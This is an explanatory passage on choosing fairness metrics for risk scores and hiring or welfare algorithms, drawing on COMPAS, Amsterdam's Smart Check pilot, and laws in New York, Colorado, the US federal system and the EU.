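The right metric for a risk score can depend on how the score is used. Take ProPublica's COMPAS counts, with Y = 1 meaning that a person reoffended. A court could detain everyone labelled higher risk, or an agency could use the same labels to offer people help with housing and work.

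| | Detention | Support |
|---|---|---|
| A false positive | Jails someone who would not have reoffended | Spends a place on someone who did not need it |
| A false negative | Frees someone who reoffends, at a cost to the victim | Leaves someone without help they needed, and may also lead to a victim |
| Who has a claim | People who would not reoffend, to stay free | People who would reoffend without help, to get it |
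| Rate that matters | False positive rate | True positive rate |
| Black people | 45% | 72% |
| White people | 23% | 52% |

When a court uses risk labels to decide whom to detain, being jailed is worth −1 to the defendant and being released is worth 0. If only people who would not reoffend have a claim to stay free, equality requires equal false positive rates. When an agency uses the labels to allocate support, a place is worth 1 to someone who would otherwise reoffend, so equality requires equal true positive rates. Both requirements have the form of equal opportunity, applied to the people who have the claim. But the same labels disadvantage Black defendants when the court uses them and white people when the agency does.

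Base rates should count in decisions about who gets support, because they show how many people in each group need it. The reason people need support makes little difference to their claim to it. If the agency knew exactly who would reoffend and had 2,000 places, offering places to the same proportion of each group would help 83% of the white people who needed support but only 63% of the Black people who did.

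The cause of the gap matters much more for detention. A court should not count the part that comes from heavier policing, since that part doesn't reflect a difference in what people did. Even where groups do offend at different rates, people can disagree about whether those whom injustice has made more likely to offend should spend more time in jail as a result.

The result for detention rests on the premise that only people who would not reoffend have a claim to stay free. Someone might reply that no court has yet convicted any of these defendants, so all of them have the same claim to stay free. On that view, the metric is demographic parity, which compares the share of each group that the court detains, here 59% of Black defendants and 35% of white defendants. Even a tool that predicted reoffending perfectly would fail parity, because the groups' reoffending rates differ.

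The published procedures also disagree about detention. Ruf and Detyniecki suggest that fairness in punitive uses often depends on what share of the people who receive a positive prediction have Y = 1. That leads to predictive parity, which COMPAS nearly satisfies. Buijsman's method would probably lead to the false positive rate, since a needless jail term is the error that hurts defendants most. The false positive rate fits the first premise better because it covers everyone with a claim to stay free, including those the court released. A gap in this rate is still only a reason to investigate, since easy cases can affect it. When predictions are used to offer support, both procedures lead to the true positive rate.

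The choice of distributive pattern matters too. The court could equalise false positive rates by levelling down, which maximin would rule out. But taken literally, maximin would have the court release everybody, because the framework counts only the people the court makes decisions about, and all of them are better off free. The court therefore has to limit itself to rules that keep crime below some level, and choosing that level is a moral decision about potential victims. The support agency might settle for a true positive rate of at least 60% in each group. It would then have to reach 75 more white people who needed help, compared with about 191 more to match the rate for Black people.

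The agency's metric would also be hard to measure. If the support works, some people who would have reoffended don't, and they appear in the records as false positives. To estimate the true positive rate, the agency would need to know how people like them fared without help.

### When a gap is large enough to act on

Sahlgren (2023) argues in *Using Fairness Metrics as Decision-Making Procedures* that a fairness metric can guide action only if it comes with a threshold for how large a gap is acceptable. Developers with several aims also need a rule for trading them off, such as always putting fairness before accuracy.

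The developer may not know which group each person belongs to. Suppose the lender in the original table guesses applicants' groups from their names and postcodes, and gets 20% of each group wrong. If those mistakes are unrelated to who gets a loan, the true positive rates will appear to be about 87% and 76% instead of 90% and 70%. The gap will look like less than 12 points instead of 20, so a lender with a 15-point limit would wrongly pass. The gap could also look too large if the lender mostly identifies the group B applicants who live in the poorest postcodes, and also refuses those applicants most often.

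Small groups also make the measured gap imprecise. With 800 repayers in group A and 500 in group B, the 95% margin of error on the lender's 20-point gap is about 4.5 points either way. With only 20 repayers in group B, it is about 20 points, so the real gap could be anywhere from almost nothing to 40 points. Detecting a smaller gap takes much more data. If both true positive rates are around 80%, the lender needs about 770 repayers in each group to distinguish a measured gap of four points from zero.

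Fan and Wang (2026), in *What Makes a Fairness Gap Actionable?*, propose a procedure for deciding what to do with such evidence. It uses four figures:

- the measured gap;
- the probability that the real gap is large enough to matter;
- the width of the margin of error;
- the number of people in the relevant subgroup with Y = 1.

The developer also considers the stakes, how much a change would cost and how easily it could be reversed. The procedure then leads to a recommendation to reduce the gap, collect more data, monitor the system or take no action.

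Suppose the lender decides that gaps above five points matter. If group B has 500 repayers, the lender can be almost certain that the real gap is larger than that, and should act. If group B has only 20, the probability that the gap exceeds five points is still roughly 93%, but the lender could collect more data because the estimate is based on so few people.

In simulations, the procedure reduced the average loss from wrong decisions by 19.2% compared with acting on the measured gap alone. It raised fewer false alarms and missed fewer real disparities. Fan and Wang also tuned a rule in one setting and tested it under five other sets of conditions. In four of them, it came within 2% of an ideal rule. Nobody can say for certain which gaps in real data deserved action, so Fan and Wang checked whether the recommendations stayed the same when they resampled the data. They acknowledge that a stable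 recommendation need not be morally right.

The saving depends on how heavily the researchers weighted each mistake, and a court would have to set its own weights. Asking for more data can also work against small minorities, who may never be numerous enough to provide it. If a remedy is cheap and easy to reverse, such as having a person review refusals, a 93% chance of a serious gap should be enough to justify it. The case for waiting is stronger when the remedy would take loans away from other people.

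### What people choose when asked

Developers usually make these choices without consulting the people affected. Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2026), in *I think this is fair*, asked 26 people without AI expertise to make them instead. In individual sessions, participants considered a system that rates people's credit as good or bad, based on a standard German dataset of 1,000 people. Using a prototype tool, they chose which features mattered for fairness, matched them with metrics, set the largest gaps they would accept and ranked their choices, explaining their reasoning aloud.

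The researchers count two of the dataset's 20 features, age and gender, as legally protected, but participants were concerned about many others. Participants also chose different metrics for different features, while experts often apply one metric to all. Their limits varied but were stricter than the limits experts typically use, such as a gap of up to ten percentage points. Some participants preferred to design their own measures.

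A study of twenty-six people can't show what the public thinks, but it does show that some people, given the chance, want more than a single metric applied to a short list of legally protected groups. A preference for stricter limits also means more when people know the consequences those limits would have, such as loans refused to others.

*Co-Designing Organizational Justice Indicators for Algorithmic Systems* (Robledo Yamamoto, Mattei and colleagues, 2026) describes three workshops with employees of Kiva, a nonprofit that arranges small loans. The nine participants came from five departments and knew the system well. The workshops took place between December 2024 and June 2025, each with two one-hour sessions. Participants discussed how Kiva should choose which borrowers to show new lenders in search results and which to recommend to existing lenders by email.

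The employees' concerns went beyond how the system distributes loans. Robledo Yamamoto and colleagues classified them using a theory of fairness in organisations, which also covers whether a process is fair and whether it treats and represents people properly. For example, a borrower might get a loan but object to how Kiva told their story. The researchers did not try to settle on a single metric. They used the employees' goals to identify a set of measures for monitoring the system and prompting discussion within Kiva.

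Kiva's employees are well placed to say which measures they would use, since they will decide what to change. But no borrowers took part in the workshops, so the evidence about borrowers' views is second-hand, and staff tend to favour the interests of the people they work with most.

Studies like these are most useful for learning how a decision affects people. Someone who has been refused credit may know about harms the developer never considered, which is a good reason to change the value assigned to a refusal. The studies are less useful for deciding who has a claim to a loan. If most participants thought that only people certain to repay had a claim, a bank would learn that its customers might accept equal opportunity, but it would still owe an explanation to an applicant who disagreed.

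## Fairness metrics in law and in deployed systems

Between 2019 and 2023, Amsterdam tried to build a fair algorithm, called Smart Check, for checking welfare applications. It gave each application a risk score, and those scoring above 0.56 went to investigators, who can ask for bank statements, call applicants in for meetings and visit their homes. The city had good reason to be careful, because an earlier national system had helped cause a scandal in which officials wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud. The Dutch government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

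Amsterdam shared its code and documents with the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports, which published its findings in June 2025 with MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. European privacy law barred the city from releasing individual records. According to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*, the journalists therefore wrote the tests, and city officials ran them and returned the totals.

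### The metric Amsterdam chose

Smart Check used 15 pieces of information, such as an applicant's assets and previous benefits, but not gender, nationality or age. The city trained it on about 3,400 past investigations. Here Y = 1 means that an application was worth investigating, so a positive prediction is a burden, as it was with COMPAS. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these figures for the original model:

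| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| False discovery rate: wrong flags as a share of all flags | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| False positive share: wrong flags as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate: wrong flags as a share of applicants with Y = 0 | 25.9% | 43.9% |

The false discovery rate is 100% minus the positive predictive value. The model was harsher on Dutch applicants by this measure, but harsher on non-Dutch applicants by the other three. The city decided to equalise the false positive share, reasoning that needless investigations harm people and that every group should therefore bear the same burden of them. It rejected the false discovery rate because it considered it more a measure of the model's efficiency than of its effect on vulnerable groups.

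The false positive share divides false positives by everyone in the group, while the false positive rate leaves out people whose applications did need investigating. The figures above imply that about 47% of Dutch applicants and 60% of non-Dutch applicants needed investigating. If the city had cut the non-Dutch false positive share to 13.7%, to match the Dutch, the model would still have wrongly flagged 34% of the non-Dutch applicants who didn't need investigating, compared with 26% of the Dutch applicants who didn't. Equalising the false positive share therefore still leaves a blameless person more likely to be flagged if they belong to the group with the higher base rate.

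The city's metric does have a practical advantage, because officials can calculate it by rechecking only the applications that the model flagged. The false positive rate also requires knowing which unflagged applications were in order, and nobody investigates those closely.

### Reweighting the data

Amsterdam tested the first model on welfare applications from April 2021 to March 2022, and investigators rechecked the flagged ones without consequences for the applicants. The model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than people with it, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. It also wrongly flagged men 14% more often than women (MIT Technology Review, republished by the Pulitzer Center as *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI*, 2025). The city ran the same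 test on its caseworkers, who instead wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

The developers then reweighted the training data, making some past cases count for more than others. Among applications that had been worth investigating, they gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to people with a non-Western one. Among applications that had not been worth investigating, they did the reverse. This weakened the link in the data between a non-Western nationality and a faulty application, so the model was less likely to rely on features that stood in for nationality.

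After the correction, Western and non-Western applicants had almost the same false positive share on the test data. But the gap in false discovery rates grew, and so did the gap in false positive rates between full-time parents and other applicants, because the city had not looked at parenthood. The bias against men, which the city had not tried to correct, remained.

The impossibility theorems don't rule out narrowing several gaps between groups at once. For example, flagging fewer non-Dutch applicants narrows the gaps in both false positive rates and the share flagged, and a more accurate model might have narrowed all the gaps. Lighthouse Reports therefore overstates the theorems when it compares reducing bias to a game of whack-a-mole, in which reducing it by one definition always increases it by another.

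The harm from reweighting depends on what a positive prediction does to people. *Reweighting is not Harmless* (2026) reports experiments in which reweighting raised the share of true cases that models missed in groups with higher base rates, by 3.9 to 6.2 percentage points across six kinds of model. If a positive prediction brings medical care, more people in those groups miss out on care. In Smart Check, a missed case spares someone an investigation, but the city believed that some people would be worse off later, when it asked them to repay money they should not have received.

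### The live pilot

In 2023 the city ran the reweighted model on nearly 1,600 real applications. The bias returned in the opposite direction, with the model now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and also more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. The model also failed at its main job, which was to reduce the number of investigations and find more errors. It sent more people to investigators, and the chance that an investigation would find an error barely changed.

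Part of the explanation is that the threshold was chosen on training data in which more than half of the cases had been worth investigating. In practice, caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people, so the threshold was much too low for that population. Lighthouse Reports points out that raising it would have corrected the number of flags but not the reversal of the bias, which nobody has fully explained.

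The difference may be partly due to chance. If half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 10% of applicants overall, a 22% difference would mean that it wrongly flagged about 88 women and 72 men, a gap that could easily arise by chance. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted another 12 months of testing and said the city could not "definitely" say that the model was not discriminating.

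The city's public description of Smart Check does not mention these results. Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* lists the system as out of use, but still states that the model treats groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics and judges applications better than staff do. Both claims reflect the tests before the pilot.

### What the Participation Council objected to

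Amsterdam also consulted the people it would be scoring. Its Participation Council, a 15-member advisory body that includes welfare recipients and their advocates, first heard about the plan in autumn 2021. The council's criticism led the city to use fewer variables and to drop age. But in March 2022 the council wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and "should be discontinued". It argued that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so scoring every applicant was disproportionate.

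Changing the fairness metric would not resolve that objection, because a model with identical error rates for every group would still put everyone who asks for help under suspicion. The city nonetheless treated the consultation as a source of improvements to the design. openresearch.amsterdam's *Guidelines for citizen participation on AI* describes the consultation as a case of "valuable input" and omits that the council had asked the city to stop.

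Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned that equalising errors by nationality could hide unfairness to smaller groups, such as migrant women. He also asked why the city did not build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied. For that algorithm, missing an eligible person would have been a more serious error than flagging an ineligible one.

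Rutger Groot Wassink, the official responsible for social affairs, ended the pilot in November 2023. He later told the city council that he would have found it very hard to justify an algorithm with "enormous bias". The city had expected the system to save €2.4 million a year. It estimated that it had spent about €500,000 on the system, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte.

The decision returned applicants to caseworkers whose errors, according to the city's analysis, affected women and Dutch nationals more. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, called this "a bit like no decision". He has a point, since the city held the model to a standard it had never applied to its staff. But the pilot had shown no gain in accuracy to justify the cost and the distrust, so the city had little reason to keep the model even if it was no more biased than the caseworkers.

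### Laws that compare selection rates

Amsterdam chose its own metric. New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, chooses one for employers that use automated tools to hire or promote people. Each year an independent auditor must calculate an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and combinations of the two:

impact ratio = group's selection rate / selection rate of the group selected most often

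If the tool gives scores instead of selecting people, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. The measure is demographic parity, expressed as a ratio, so a tool that picked people at random would do very well. The employer must publish the results, but the law sets no minimum ratio and does not require the employer to change anything. The city is therefore committed to the view that the public should know about unequal selection, but it leaves open whether unequal selection is wrong.

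*Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) cites a study by Wright and others in which only 5% of 391 employers had posted an audit, and 96% of the posted audits reported ratios above 0.80. These figures are weak evidence about hiring tools in general, because employers largely judge for themselves whether the law covers their tool, and an employer whose tool has a low ratio has a reason to decide that it does not.

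The 0.80 benchmark comes from the four-fifths rule in federal guidelines of 1978. If a group's selection rate is below four-fifths of the highest group's rate, federal agencies generally treat this as evidence of adverse impact. The employer can respond by showing that the selection procedure is related to the job. The rule thus uses a loose form of demographic parity as evidence, not as a definition of fairness. The moral position behind it is that unequal selection needs a justification, which an accurate test of ability can provide. The rule does not measure whether the test makes more mistakes about qualified people in one group than in another.

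The guidelines apply the American doctrine of disparate impact, under which a neutral rule can be unlawful because of its effects, even if nobody meant to discriminate. In April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, "Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy", directing federal agencies to make enforcement on this basis a low priority. The order names no metric, but it uses "equality of opportunity" to mean treating individuals alike regardless of race or sex, which is close to careers open to talents, and describes pressure to equalise results as a threat to it. Hardt, Price and Srebro used almost the same phrase for a metric that usually requires different thresholds for different groups.

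An executive order cannot repeal a statute, and Congress wrote disparate impact into employment law in 1991, so workers can still sue. States can also enforce their own laws. But American employers now have less reason to fear a federal investigation over their selection rates.

### Laws that leave the metric open

Colorado has moved away from comparing groups. Its 2024 law would have required companies to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, but did not specify a measure of it. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* replaced that law in 2026, before it took effect, with duties that begin on 1 January 2027. A company must tell people when an automated system materially influences an important decision about them, such as one about a job, a loan or a home. If the decision goes against someone, the company must explain the system's role within 30 days. The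 person can then correct false information and ask for a review by a human with the power to change the result, as far as this is commercially reasonable.

None of these duties requires a company to compare error rates or selection rates. They let each person challenge a decision, which error rates do not, but individual challenges are unlikely to reveal a pattern like the one in the COMPAS data. The right to correction allows an applicant to correct a wrong income figure but not a score. These duties might not apply to a tool like Smart Check, because the law excludes activities relating to fraud-prevention technology.

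The details were still unsettled in late 2026. The attorney general published interim draft rules in October. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) objected in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that businesses had only an informal assurance that enforcement would focus on "egregious and intentional violations". On 20 November, Zweifel-Keegan (2026) confirmed in *A view from DC* that the January date still stood.

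The European Union's AI Act requires developers of "high-risk" systems to examine training and test data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take appropriate steps against them. These systems include those used for hiring, credit scoring and deciding who gets public benefits. The Act does not name a metric or limit the size of any gap between groups, but developers must record in their technical documentation which metrics they used to measure potentially discriminatory effects. They therefore have to make the moral choice of which metrics to use and write it down, but they do not have to defend it to the people affected.

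These duties were due to apply in August 2026, but Galdón-Clavell reports that a May 2026 agreement to simplify the rules moved the deadline for uses such as hiring to 2 December 2027. Europe's standards bodies have been drafting a standard on managing bias. If the EU formally recognises it, developers who follow it will be legally presumed to comply with the parts of the Act it covers. A technical committee could then make choices that the legislators avoided.

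### When thresholds may differ by group

In American employment, using a different threshold for each group is mostly illegal. During the 1980s, government employment offices ranked job seekers' test scores within their own racial group, much as Roemer proposes ranking people within types. Congress banned the practice in 1991, barring employers from adjusting employment test scores or using "different cutoff scores" on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Lawyers can dispute whether every hiring algorithm counts as a test, but an employer that used the 2016 paper's method to set thresholds by race would be taking a serious legal risk. Federal credit law also bars lenders, with narrow exceptions, from considering an applicant's race or sex in a credit decision.

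An employer has more freedom before it uses a tool. It can compare several models and choose one that is equally accurate but has a smaller gap, provided the model applies the same rule to every applicant. Changing the selection method after seeing the results is riskier. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the US Supreme Court ruled against a city that had discarded a firefighters' promotion exam because of the racial pattern in the scores. To discard it lawfully, the city would have needed strong evidence that using the exam would make it liable for disparate impact.

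Under American law, the main question is whether the employer used group membership to decide, so the law may allow a model that applies group thresholds only in effect, like the one Wilms and Heitz describe, and forbid an explicit rule with the same results. There is a reason for this distinction, since people can see and resent an explicit racial cut-off in a way that they cannot with a choice of features. But anyone who objects to group thresholds because they hold people to different standards should object to both the model and the explicit rule.

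Courts have also disagreed about using group membership to make predictions more accurate. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed COMPAS to take a defendant's sex into account, partly because this improved its accuracy, including for women. Five years earlier, the EU's Court of Justice had put equal treatment first, ruling that insurers could no longer charge men and women different prices, however well sex predicted their claims.

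European law leaves some room for positive action. For example, where women are under-represented, an employer may prefer a woman to an equally qualified man, provided it also considers each candidate's individual circumstances. An automatic lower threshold for women would go further. Under strict conditions, the AI Act lets developers process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to detect and correct bias, but this does not permit them to use ethnicity in the decision itself. Similarly, Amsterdam's developers used nationality to reweight the data, but not as an input to the finished model.

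### What auditors can measure

Lighthouse Reports could publish error rates by group because investigators had rechecked the applications. Auditors of hiring systems seldom have comparable data. Galdón-Clavell examined about 497,000 pairings of candidates and vacancies from 2017 to 2022 at Barcelona Activa, the city's public employment service. Its staff search for candidates on TalentClue, a commercial platform, and draw up shortlists for employers. The records did not include candidates' skills or experience, so the audit could compare selection rates but not true positive rates.

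Overall, the service looked fair to women, who made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired. The shortlists looked different:

| Type of job | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.03 |
| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.76 |
| Salary of €15,000 to €24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.79 |
| Salary above €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.83 |

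An audit that reported only the overall figures would have missed the gap in full-time work. But without data on experience, these figures cannot show whether qualified women were less likely than qualified men to reach a shortlist. They also cannot show who was responsible, because TalentClue let staff filter candidates by sex and age, and nobody recorded when they did so. The overall gap in shortlisting fell from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022, so an auditor's verdict would also have depended on the year.

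Auditors sometimes do not know which groups people belong to. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) tests a method for detecting bias without demographic data on a system that contributed to indirect discrimination in checks on Dutch students between 2012 and 2023. Hilde Weerts, whose work on group thresholds came up earlier, argues in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination* that people can only really establish discrimination after it has happened. She would rather address its causes than rely on optimising a model afterwards.

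### Tools built to different metrics

Many employers buy one tool to read CVs, another to rank candidates and perhaps a third to score interviews. In *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution*, Sharma and Molamohammadi (2026) point out that each vendor may have chosen a different fairness metric, so every tool can pass its own test while the hiring process as a whole satisfies none of the metrics.

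In an invented example, the first tool satisfies demographic parity by passing 400 people from each group, but it is worse at identifying qualified people in group B. The second satisfies equalised odds among the people it assesses, passing 90% of the qualified and 10% of the unqualified in both groups.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| of these, qualified | 500 | 250 |
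| Passed by the first tool | 400 | 400 |
| of these, qualified | 360 | 150 |
| Passed by both tools | 328 | 160 |
| of these, qualified | 324 | 135 |
| **Overall selection rate** | 32.8% | 16.0% |
| **Overall true positive rate** | 324 / 500 = 65% | 135 / 250 = 54% |

Both vendors can truthfully advertise a fair product, but the employer's overall process fails demographic parity, equal opportunity and the four-fifths rule, with a selection-rate ratio of 0.49. The first tool rejected 100 qualified people in group B. The second vendor never sees them, so they don't lower its tool's true positive rate.

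Tools that each pass a fairness test can fail it in combination, even when they all use the same metric. If three tools in a row each select group B at 85% of group A's rate, each passes the four-fifths rule, but the combined ratio is 0.85 × 0.85 × 0.85, or about 0.61.

Sharma and Molamohammadi recommend that vendors disclose which metric they used and that auditors test the whole process. Disclosure would have warned this employer that the two tools followed different metrics, but only a test of the whole process would have revealed the result. Such tests are hard to arrange because vendors protect their methods as trade secrets and hiring platforms often hold the data on applicants. Local Law 144 imposes duties on employers but not on vendors. Colorado's new law requires developers to tell their customers about a system's known limitations, but it does not specifically require them to name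 the fairness metric they used.
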